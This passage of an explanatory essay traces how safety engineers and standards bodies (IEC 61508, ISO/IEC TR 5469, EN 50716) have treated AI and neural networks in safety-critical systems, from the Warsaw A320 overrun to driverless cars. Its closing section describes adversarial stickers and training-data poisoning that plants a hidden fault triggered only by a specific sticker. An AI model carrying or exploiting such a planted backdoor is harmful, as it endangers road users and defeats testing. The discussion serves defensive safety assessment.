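| Spoilers | At least 6.3 tonnes on each main landing gear, or both sets of main wheels turning at a speed equivalent to 72 knots |
| Reverse thrust | At least 6.3 tonnes on each main landing gear |
| Wheel brakes | Both sets of main wheels turning at 80% of a reference speed that the computer worked out |

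The pilots had banked the aircraft against an expected crosswind, so the right wheels touched down first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left wheels followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reverse thrust started to work only then, and the wheel brakes took another four seconds. The crew could not override the computer's conditions. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. The commission recommended that Airbus look into letting pilots use spoilers and reverse thrust in an emergency even if those conditions were not met.

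Harper was therefore wrong about the wheel brakes, which depended on wheel speed, not weight. His defence does not apply to the spoilers either, because they rise on both wings and so would not brake one side harder than the other. A better reason for holding back spoilers and reverse thrust until the aircraft was on the ground is that they are dangerous in the air. A thrust reverser that deployed in flight had brought down the Lauda Air Boeing 767 two years earlier.

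In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996), Clive Leyman, an aeronautical engineer with past connections to Airbus, calculated that the wings still held up 49.5 of the aircraft's 58.8 tonnes when the nose wheel came down. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, less than the 12.6 needed to satisfy the weight condition on both sides. Spoilers would have put more weight on the wheels by removing much of the lift, but the computer would not deploy them until the wheels carried enough weight.

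The alternative condition failed because of the water. Leyman concluded that the tyres were aquaplaning, or sliding on a film of water, so the wheels did not turn fast enough to release the spoilers or the brakes. He then estimated where the aircraft would have stopped under different circumstances:

| Circumstances | Stopping point, measured from the start of the runway |
|---|---|
| As they were | 3,160 m |
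| Braking starts once one main landing gear and the nose wheel are down | 2,745 m |
| No aquaplaning, so braking also starts on time | About 2,350 m |
| Airspeed and tailwind within Lufthansa's limits | 2,225 m |

Any one of these changes would have kept the aircraft on the runway, although the new braking logic would have left only 55 metres. That margin is uncertain because Leyman had to estimate some of the aircraft's characteristics. (His discussion gives 2,510 metres for the new braking logic, but his table gives that figure only with the aquaplaning removed as well.) Leyman did not think it useful to pick out one cause.

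Höhl and Ladkin (1997) analysed the accident with a formal method for tracing causes and found that the official conclusions omitted some fundamental factors mentioned elsewhere in the report. For example, the official statement of causes does not mention the embankment, although hitting it broke open the fuel tanks and started the fire.

Harper was right that a system can follow its specification and still contribute to an accident. But Warsaw is a weak example of a limit set by the environment, because engineers had chosen the speeds at which the braking system would work. Leyman calculated that it would work up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa let its pilots add up to 20 knots when they expected windshear, which left a margin of three knots in gusty weather. Airbus allowed only 15 knots. Leyman understood that Airbus later changed the logic so that the aircraft lost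 some lift immediately on touchdown. The accident is better described as a failure of validation, because the specified behaviour was not what a fast landing on a flooded runway required.

### Layers of simple behaviour

Harper thought engineers might be using the wrong kind of AI, and he did not want them to refuse it forever. Early robots read their sensors, built a model of the world, planned a series of actions, and then carried out the plan. This worked in tidy rooms with plain walls, but outdoors the model kept changing. Some robots stood still while they revised their plans, and others acted on old plans and bumped into things. Many mistook their own shadows for objects, especially in the early morning and late afternoon, when shadows were long.

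Leveson's story reminded Harper of these robots. He guessed that the car had a similar design and could not update its model fast enough. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car that takes half a second to update its model has moved 14 metres by the time it acts.

He preferred the approach of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who built robots from layers of simple behaviour. A warehouse cart might have three:

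1. The bottom layer turns away from anything closer than one metre.
2. The middle layer follows the aisle.
3. The top layer heads for the charging point when the battery is low.

Each layer reads the sensors independently and does its whole job without building a general model of the world. All three run at the same time. If two layers send commands to the motors, the higher one suppresses the lower. Harper's best example was a robot by Jonathan Connell that collected empty drinks cans in a working office and avoided people who walked in and out.

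Harper thought this design would suit safety-critical systems because each layer is simple and the layers don't have to coordinate their timing, so there is less to go wrong. But the cart's top layer has priority, so when the battery is low it can suppress the layer that avoids obstacles, and the cart might run into somebody standing in front of the charging point. In ELEKTRA, by contrast, nothing could overrule the safety rules. An assessor of the cart would need to show that the top layer never takes over near an obstacle, which means examining the layers together.

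To make such behaviour predictable, Harper looked to stability proofs of a kind named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The engineer chooses a quantity that measures how far the system is from where it should be, and proves that it always shrinks. Suppose the cart is *x* metres from the middle of the aisle and steers back at a speed of 2*x* metres per second, while a sloping floor pushes it sideways at *d* metres per second. Its distance from the middle then changes at the rate

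−2*x* + *d*.

The quantity to reduce is *x*², which changes at the rate 2*x*(−2*x* + *d*). This rate is negative whenever the cart is further than *d*/2 from the middle. If the push never exceeds 0.4 metres per second, a cart that starts in the middle can't drift more than 0.2 metres, so it will never touch the shelves 0.3 metres away on each side. A lasting push of more than 0.6 metres per second could force it into the shelves, even if it steers exactly as designed.

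Engineers could then ask how often such a push occurs. If forklift trucks shove the cart into the shelves once in 1,000 hours, better software can't prevent those collisions. Harper suggested there might be little point in reducing the system's own failure rate below about a tenth of this environmental rate. Here that would be once in 10,000 hours, for a total of 1.1 collisions per 1,000 hours. Perfect software would reduce the total only to 1.0. But as at Warsaw, people can change the limit, here by moving the shelves or keeping the forklifts away.

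The proof also assumes that the cart's position is measured correctly. If the camera system misidentifies a shadow as the middle of the aisle, the cart will steer stably towards the shadow, and possibly into the shelves. Better architecture might therefore not have helped Leveson's car. Harper did not know how that car worked and asked her for details. Carnegie Mellon University's *No Hands Across America!* describes RALPH, an earlier program that used video images to find the road and choose a steering direction. If the car had a similar system, the shadow could have caused a steering error even with no delay in planning.

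### The ten-year forecast

Harper expected practical industrial use of these methods to be some years away, "perhaps as much as 10 years", and thought the prospects for sufficiently rigorous methods were good. He had little evidence. One German method used stability theory to steer a robot towards its goals and away from hazards, but had no procedure for deriving either from a customer's requirements. Another approach, viability theory, needed too much computation to be a practical design tool. Harper's own method had worked in simulations of a cart that balances a pole, and he was still completing the physical version. He reported that researchers in the field had largely abandoned layered designs like Connell's in favour of machine learning.

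The basic disagreements remained in 2009, when EE Journal's *Safety and Aristotle* described thoughtful people on the York mailing list who discussed issues at length and still could not agree on "some pretty fundamental things".

Alan Winfield, who had written a paper with Harper on his method, gave a more direct answer in *Part 1: Autonomous Systems and Safety* (2017). He wrote that systems such as autopilots still did not learn, because learning would invalidate their certification. The rapid progress in AI had come from neural networks, which were even harder to assess. Someone may have certified a layered controller without attracting much notice, but Harper's forecast had failed for the field as a whole. Driverless taxis eventually reached public roads through the kind of trial Harper had warned against.

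Frith's question was still open in June 2023. That month, a member of a later safety mailing list wrote that industry was not trying to use "on-line" AI, which learns in service, for safety functions. All the work he saw used "off-line" AI, which finishes learning before it enters service. Another member, Les, replied that regulators who clung to old processes were "likely to be overrun". Frith had voiced a similar fear in 2000, that users would ignore the safety community.

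## 2001 to 2026: from advice against AI to conditions for its use

Frith's clients wanted AI in their products, and advice to refuse it did not cover what evidence would change an assessor's mind. In *Establishing safety criteria for artificial neural networks*, Kurd and Kelly of the University of York proposed four properties that a neural network should have before anyone argued that it was safe. They thought earlier researchers had concentrated on performance. Combining diverse networks or adding error bars may improve the answers, but neither shows an assessor what function a network has learned. Published methods for developing networks also tended to leave out hazard analysis.

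### Four criteria for a neural network

Kurd and Kelly's criteria apply to the finished network, whereas assessors of conventional software mostly looked at how developers had worked. The criteria were meant for networks doing jobs where conventional software could not offer the same advantages.

Kurd and Kelly's most basic requirement is that the network computes the right function. This guards against cases like the pump unit with swapped weights, which passes its tests and then misses a failing pump. The network may cover only part of the intended function, as long as the developers can find and deal with every hazard in that part. For example, a pump monitor might be approved only for use above freezing. Kurd and Kelly wanted developers to work out what the weights and units inside the network contribute, because they did not think it was enough to vary the inputs and watch the outputs.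 This is very hard in an ordinary network, where each function is spread over many weights, so they suggested building networks from modules with separate functions.

They also required behaviour to stay predictable and repeatable while a network learns. The danger is that new training can spoil an answer that used to be right, which is called forgetting. Suppose the pump unit gives a warning when temperature and vibration are both 0.9, where *s* is 0.07, but the pump turns out to be healthy. The training procedure lowers each weight by 0.09, to 0.71 and 1.41. At the same readings *s* is now −0.092, so the false alarm has gone. But at a temperature of 0.7 and a vibration of 1, *s* has fallen from 0.06 to −0.093. The training has accidentally removed a warning that the specification requires, and the two tests that covered the unit's whole program still pass.

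Kurd and Kelly suggested using constraints from the hazard analysis to restrict what a network may learn. The pump unit could reject any update that makes the temperature weight negative, or that takes *s* to zero or below at the point where the warning disappeared. Together, these checks would also protect the warning at every higher temperature.

A network should also tolerate faulty inputs, either by detecting and suppressing them or by staying in a safe state. Kurd and Kelly thought some applications might not need this criterion, and defined a faulty input as one outside the specified set. That definition is too narrow for the pump. A vibration reading of −3 is easy to reject, but a broken sensor may send a constant 0, which is valid. *s* can then be at most 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the unit will never give another warning.

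Finally, the network must not produce hazardous outputs, whatever inputs it receives. A simple monitor can enforce this when some outputs are always dangerous, such as a rudder angle beyond a certain limit. This doesn't work for the pump unit, which has only two outputs. Silence is correct unless the pump is failing, so a monitor would need its own way of detecting failure.

The paper named possible methods for meeting each criterion but did not work out the arguments in detail. It also warned of a conflict between safety and performance. Developers may have to restrict a network to argue that it is safe, for instance by letting it learn during development but not in service. Too many restrictions could remove the reason for using a network.

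### Limits built into the rules

Kurd and Kelly later turned to a constrained network whose rules people could read and limit. For example, a boiler controller might have one rule that runs the burner at 70% of full power when the pressure is 6 bar or less, and another that runs it at 10% when the pressure is 10 bar or more. Between those pressures, the controller would mix the two settings in proportion, so at 8 bar the burner would run at 40%.

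Training can adjust both settings, but only within limits that engineers have approved, say 60% to 80% for low pressure and 0% to 20% for high pressure. The controller's output at 8 bar will then stay between 30% and 50%, whatever it learns. An assessor can check this once, and later training can't invalidate it. Limits on the pump unit's individual weights didn't give this protection, because those weights had no meaning on their own.

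The restrictions have drawbacks. If the boiler would run best at 90% when the pressure is low, this controller can never learn to run it at that level. The number of rules also grows quickly. Ten inputs, each divided into three bands, could require 3¹⁰ (59,049) rules, all of which someone would have to read and bound. And the limits protect only against hazards that somebody thought of. On a cold morning the pressure is zero, so the controller would run the burner at 60% or more and might crack the metal, as the three-rule expert system would.

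### Classes and usage levels

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC took a broader approach in January 2024 with *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards published the same text as India's national version, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). TR 5469 offers only guidance, so it could not remove the row on AI fault correction from the tables of IEC 61508. One annex goes through those tables and explains how each technique might apply to AI, but for that row it notes only that the entry is under review.

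The main new idea is to sort AI by how far engineers can verify it and by what it does in the system. TR 5469 has three technology classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the AI under existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.
- **Class III:** nobody knows a suitable set of methods.

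One product may contain components of several classes. The libraries that carry out a neural network's arithmetic are ordinary programs and belong in class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in class II or III.

Engineers can treat a model as class I, whatever the technique is called, if they set its numbers by hand or can analyse and verify them after training. The pump unit might qualify, since it has only two weights and a constant, and a short proof shows when it must give a warning. A network with 241 weights probably would not. An expert system with readable rules might, which agrees with Ladkin's view that most AI of that older kind can be verified by standard methods. Parnas would probably have objected, because a person can read every rule of thumb in a program and still not know what hundreds of them will do together.

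The other scale is the usage level. The examples in this table are for a boiler.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, which can act on its decisions automatically | A network shuts off the burner when the water is low |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but can't make its decisions automatically | A network looks for faults in the water gauge and reports them |
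| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool helps to write the shut-off program |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't decide automatically | An AI tool helps to write the program that reports gauge faults |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A network runs the burner, which affects how often the shut-off has to act |
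| D | Kept apart, so that it can't affect the safety function | A network on a separate computer predicts fuel orders |

For class I, developers follow the existing standards at every level. For class II at levels A1 to C, they add requirements suited to the use. For class III at those levels, TR 5469 offers no solution. At level D, existing standards are enough for any class because the engineers have shown that the AI can't interfere. The AI may continue learning in service only at level D.

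This scheme clearly improves on the 1997 draft's single row about fault correction. Under that draft, a developer who wanted a network to control the burner and one who wanted it to replace the burner's shut-off had to argue over what "fault correction" covered. The scheme puts the first use at level C and the second at level A1. It also covers AI as a development tool, which the old row did not.

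But a developer has to settle the hardest part of the safety argument before knowing a network's class, which is II if suitable extra methods exist and III if they don't. Two competent assessors might disagree about the class. The classification table also has no column for SILs, so a network at level A1 gets the same entry whether its function is SIL 1 or SIL 4, although by the 1993 arithmetic the evidence needed may differ by a factor of 1,000. TR 5469 leaves developers to plan their testing according to the level of safety required.

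### A camera that looks for pedestrians

TR 5469 applies the scheme to a car in which a deep neural network interprets camera images. One layer of the car's software plans the route, steers and brakes. A separate protection layer identifies conditions that call for a protective stop. The example covers the camera, its network and the monitors that check them, but leaves out the radar and laser sensors.

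The network is at level A1 because it belongs to a safety-related system that can act without a person. Here the AI can be part of the protection, whereas in 2000 Harper had advised developers to isolate AI behind conventional components.

To find the class, developers ask whether they can specify what a pedestrian looks like and see how the network reaches its answers. They ask whether the network works on pictures that fall between those it learned from, whether it can detect surroundings that differ from its training data, and whether small changes in a picture alter its answer. They also ask what would make two networks usefully different and how far to trust a network's reported confidence.

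TR 5469 puts the network in class II because methods exist for dealing with these properties, which does not mean that the methods work well enough for a particular car. For example, "detect every pedestrian on the road" is a reasonable safety goal, but no specification can list every kind of pedestrian, and TR 5469 gives a person in a wheelchair as a case that developers might overlook. It refers to existing standards for person detectors, which break the task into measurable parts, such as how many pixels must return a value within a given tolerance. Such a requirement can be tested whatever technology the detector uses, but meeting it does not establish that the network recognises everyone who might cross the road.

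A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 illustrates how much can depend on the surrounding design. An experimental Uber car hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Ladkin (2024) recounts in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the car had sensed her but kept changing how it classified her in the last five seconds. Uber was using its own braking system instead of the automatic one Volvo had built into the car, and Uber's system did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision.

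A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 83 metres in five seconds and needs about 20 metres to stop under hard braking. A simple monitor that braked for any solid object in the car's path would not have needed to distinguish a person from a bicycle. It would also brake for some harmless objects, and on a busy road a needless stop can cause a crash. The trade-off between missing real hazards and stopping needlessly belongs in the hazard analysis, where an assessor can examine it.

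### Controllers that learn in flight

Ladkin objected that TR 5469 does not describe adaptive control, one of the earliest safety-critical uses of neural networks. The text he quotes divides an AI system into a model, which holds knowledge, and an algorithm, which extracts information from it. He compares the model to an oracle that answers questions. The algorithm is supposed to be like an ordinary software library, so engineers can handle it under existing standards.

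That picture suits a system that recognises images, and even some programs that prove theorems, but not a flight controller in which a neural network sends commands to the control surfaces. Nobody could treat that controller as routine library code, because it contains the AI, carries out the purpose of the whole system, and may crash the aircraft if it gives the wrong command.

The wording Ladkin quotes apparently comes from a draft. The published text divides an AI system differently, into a model that does the calculation and parameters that hold most of the knowledge about the application. In a neural network, the model corresponds to the program and the parameters to the weights. A flight controller with fixed weights fits that description fairly well. Ladkin's main distinction, between the controller's commands and the "prediction" that the algorithm produces, was also weaker than he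 suggested. As he acknowledged, the text gives a prediction only as an example.

He was right about controllers that keep learning, because the committee has restated the old objection to adaptive systems as a limit on their use. The published scheme allows learning in service only at level D. The learning network that NASA wanted for damaged aircraft would be the crew's main protection, so it could not be at level D, and the scheme therefore rules it out.

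That boundary is hard to get round by testing. Ladkin cites a 2010 account by Nguyen and Jacklin in which engineers verified adaptive neural flight controls by simulating them under a very large number of randomly chosen conditions. Even when a controller's weights are fixed, there are too many combinations of speed, height and other conditions to test them all. If the controller has 241 weights that can change, its behaviour depends on 241 more quantities.

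Ladkin proposed describing AI models by their precision, accuracy and traceability. A question is precise if it has a definite answer in the real world, such as whether a barrier is down. Whether a medical scan looks abnormal is a vaguer question, but a network may still be accurate if its answers agree with experts and with what later happens to the patient. The network is traceable if it can also give the steps that justify its answer, for instance by marking the parts of the body it has identified and the areas that may be abnormal. With these terms, an assessor could accept a vague task but still require an explanation for the answer. Ladkin did not explain how to use them to measure risk.

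He also wanted training to give the same result whatever the order of the examples, and cited researchers who had found networks that lack this property. A program also lacks it if it estimates a number by starting at 0 and moving halfway towards each example. If the examples are 10 and then 20, the estimate moves to 5 and ends at 12.5. In the opposite order, it moves to 10 and stays there. The records that the assessors of 1997 wanted would make it possible to reproduce the 12.5 exactly, but would give no reason to prefer it to 10.

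Aircraft certification does not depend on TR 5469. SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have worked on a separate standard for machine learning, the family of techniques that includes neural networks.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

Ladkin pointed out that courts may treat even an advisory text from IEC as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done. Developers still can't claim to comply with TR 5469, because it contains no requirements. The requirements are to come from a new edition of IEC 61508 and a specification called TS 22440.

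The IEC committee circulated a draft of part 3, the software part, for a vote between 21 February and 16 May 2025. It registered the final draft on 1 June 2026. Voting on the final texts of part 1 (general requirements) and part 7 (techniques) closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition, which will replace the 2010 edition.

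The new edition uses the classes from TR 5469 to define which AI it covers. Under the 2025 draft of part 1, the standard applied to class I, and to class II in combination with the additional requirements of TS 22440. For class III, the draft mentioned only that engineers could apply SILs to the hardware that runs the software. The corresponding sentence in the 2025 draft of part 3 was unfinished. It applied the standard to class I, then named classes II and III without stating how to treat them. The summary of changes in the final part 1 still includes a clarification about AI in terms of these classes.

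A developer would therefore find AI addressed at the start of the standard rather than in a table of optional techniques. For a class II network, the draft replaces a recommendation against AI with requirements. For class III, it may be stricter than the old table row, which left room for exceptions. A developer who uses a technique outside the standard's scope may still persuade an assessor with a good argument that the product is safe, but could hardly claim that the software complies with the standard.

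Other changes affect AI without mentioning it. According to the summary for part 7, the committee has rewritten the annex on software proven in use, adding new explanations and examples. Developers of a fixed neural network with a long service record would look there for help. IEC also lists clearer requirements for formal methods throughout development among the changes to part 3.

TS 22440 has the same title as TR 5469 but is meant to contain requirements. DIN, the German standards body, lists three subjects for part 1 on its page *Artificial intelligence*: AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. BSI, the British standards body, says the specification covers all types of AI, treats machine learning in particular detail, and considers how security threats can affect safety.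 Part 3, a collection of examples, was still a committee draft in 2026, and the ISO/IEC comment period closed on 11 April.

If the new IEC 61508 keeps the scope of the 2025 draft and comes out before TS 22440 is complete, it will rely on unfinished requirements for class II networks. Developers of these networks would then have to agree with an assessor on the missing evidence, much as in 1998.

Shortly before the group met in Sydney, Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, explained the reasons for the work in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025). He wrote that engineers who used AI in a safety function would currently have to explain why they had taken the risk, but that engineers might one day have to explain why they had not used it, if it would have prevented an accident. Some of his colleagues thought that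 day would never come, and others thought it had already come for simpler tasks than driving.

Kindermann worried more about a lack of ordinary discipline than about the lack of new science. He described people who put data into a system and "cheer if it showed nice behaviour", and wanted them to manage requirements and versions and to prove that their concept was valid. In 1997, the assessors had found similar faults in the engine project. A standard can correct such faults by requiring records, but it can't supply a test of whether the data represents the real world if nobody has invented one.

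### Railways: a wider row and a narrower scope

The railway committee still advises against AI in safety functions and has tried to explain that advice better. In the current standard, EN 50716, published in 2023, it widened the table row from fault correction to AI in general, so a developer can no longer argue that a neural network for recognising signals falls outside it.

Some readers misunderstood the wider wording and took the row to cover AI tools used in an office to write or check software, as well as AI running on a train. In April 2026 CENELEC issued a draft amendment to clarify that the table is for the architecture of software that performs a function while the railway is running. The table does not apply directly to support tools, or to the production of source code and of the data that adapts a program to a particular site. Comments on the draft closed on 26 June 2026.

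The difference matters because people can check what a tool produces. If an AI tool writes a program for a level crossing, engineers can read the program, test it and try to prove that it lowers the barrier in time, without having to trust the tool's reasoning. They have no such program to examine if a neural network decides when to lower the barrier.

AI tools can make old records useless. Suppose engineers use an online service to generate 500 tests, and two years later an assessor asks why none of them covers a failed sensor. By then the company may have replaced its model several times, and the same request may produce different tests. The draft amendment therefore asks developers to consider keeping local copies and to record the versions of the models and data that a tool relies on. This extends the 1997 advice about recording random numbers to models developers do not own.

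For AI in the running system, the draft separates conventional work from learned behaviour. It treats building the model and the training algorithm as ordinary software engineering, so developers must follow the usual requirements for the SIL of the function. It describes the training data as "likely to be an incomplete representation of all possible input states". This attention to the data recalls the assessors of 1997, who treated it as part of the program.

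CENELEC lists four difficulties that it does not expect existing techniques, or those under development, to solve with any certainty:

1. The training data must be accurate and so complete that the railway is unlikely to meet a situation it lacks.
2. Engineers can't tell how much of the trained software their tests have covered, or make up for this by analysing its structure.
3. They can't easily establish that the network has learned the intended function, since its value lies in handling cases that nobody defined.
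4. An attacker may deceive the network with small changes to its input, and it may rely on patterns that have no causal connection with the right answer.

The claim about structure is fair for the large networks needed to read signals or spot people on the track, but it is too sweeping for very small ones. Engineers can analyse the pump unit completely, and a constrained network has readable rules so that they can analyse it.

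The committee said it left the recommendations unchanged because standards for verifying AI in safety-critical work were still at an early stage, and it had no mature standard to cite if it relaxed the advice. But it was willing to encourage AI in software with no safety function, where EN 50716 makes no recommendation for or against it.

### Old objections in the new texts

The new texts do answer the objection that "AI" is too vague a category to regulate. TR 5469 classifies a system the same way whether or not it is called AI. The existing autopilots that Harper had asked about, with rules that engineers wrote and verified, are in class I.

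They also give a partial answer to the complaint of Nabney and colleagues that few objective tests existed for training data. TR 5469 links the data to the hazard analysis through four questions, which the pump monitor can illustrate:

- Does the data include every hazardous situation that the analysis found? If frost is on the list, there must be readings taken in frost.
- Does it cover the reasonable variations, such as light and heavy frost, or new and worn pumps?
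- Is there enough of it, and is it varied enough, for each situation?
- Do the answers stay the same when a reading changes in a way that should not matter?

Suppose the developers distinguish five ranges of temperature, four ages of pump and three loads, which makes 60 situations. By the 1993 arithmetic, showing a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 tests without a failure for one situation and 17,940 for all 60. An overall test would need only 299 readings, but might include none from worn pumps in heavy frost. Like a proof, the method still can't reveal a hazard missing from the analysis.

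TR 5469 mostly restates the difficulties of the 1990s with specifications, traceability and test coverage. Its annex accepts structural coverage for the code that describes a network, but says this coverage is less informative than it is for ordinary code. The two tests that fully cover the pump program are an extreme example. The annex adds that adequate coverage of the possible inputs may be hard to achieve. TR 5469 describes formal proof as possible to some extent, but hardly for a whole AI system.

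TR 5469 is clearer than the earlier guidelines about how safety measures interfere with each other. In conventional software, engineers can usually design a separate protection for each hazard and test each one alone, as with ELEKTRA's prohibitions. But adding frosty readings to a network's training data may also change its answers in hot weather, as the pump unit's lost warning shows. Developers have to repeat the old tests after every such improvement, and even then they learn only about the cases they tested.

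Drift is another problem that Paven described in 1996. The suggested remedy is retraining, with the update procedure planned from the start of the design. Developers can decide in advance which events will trigger an update, what they will retest and who must approve the result. This works for a network that engineers retrain once a year and then freeze again. It helps less with a network that changes every night because, as Littlewood and Strigini argued about repairs, experience with the previous version is weak evidence about the next.

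The 1990s debate had given little attention to people who set out to deceive a network. TR 5469 describes experiments in which researchers caused large errors by attaching stickers to objects. Attackers may also tamper with the training data to plant a fault that normal tests do not trigger. If a network misread a speed limit only when a certain sticker was on the sign, testing it on a million ordinary photographs without a failure would provide almost no evidence about how it handles that sticker, because the operational profile changes as soon as somebody decides to use the sticker.

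Developers can train a network on altered pictures or try to remove the alterations before the network processes them, but TR 5469 cites studies in which such defences failed. It recommends judging how likely an attack is in each system. If the only people who could attack a machine are those it might injure, developers may sometimes reasonably leave out the protection. This reasoning does not apply to road signs, because anyone can reach one and the people put at risk are strangers to the attacker.
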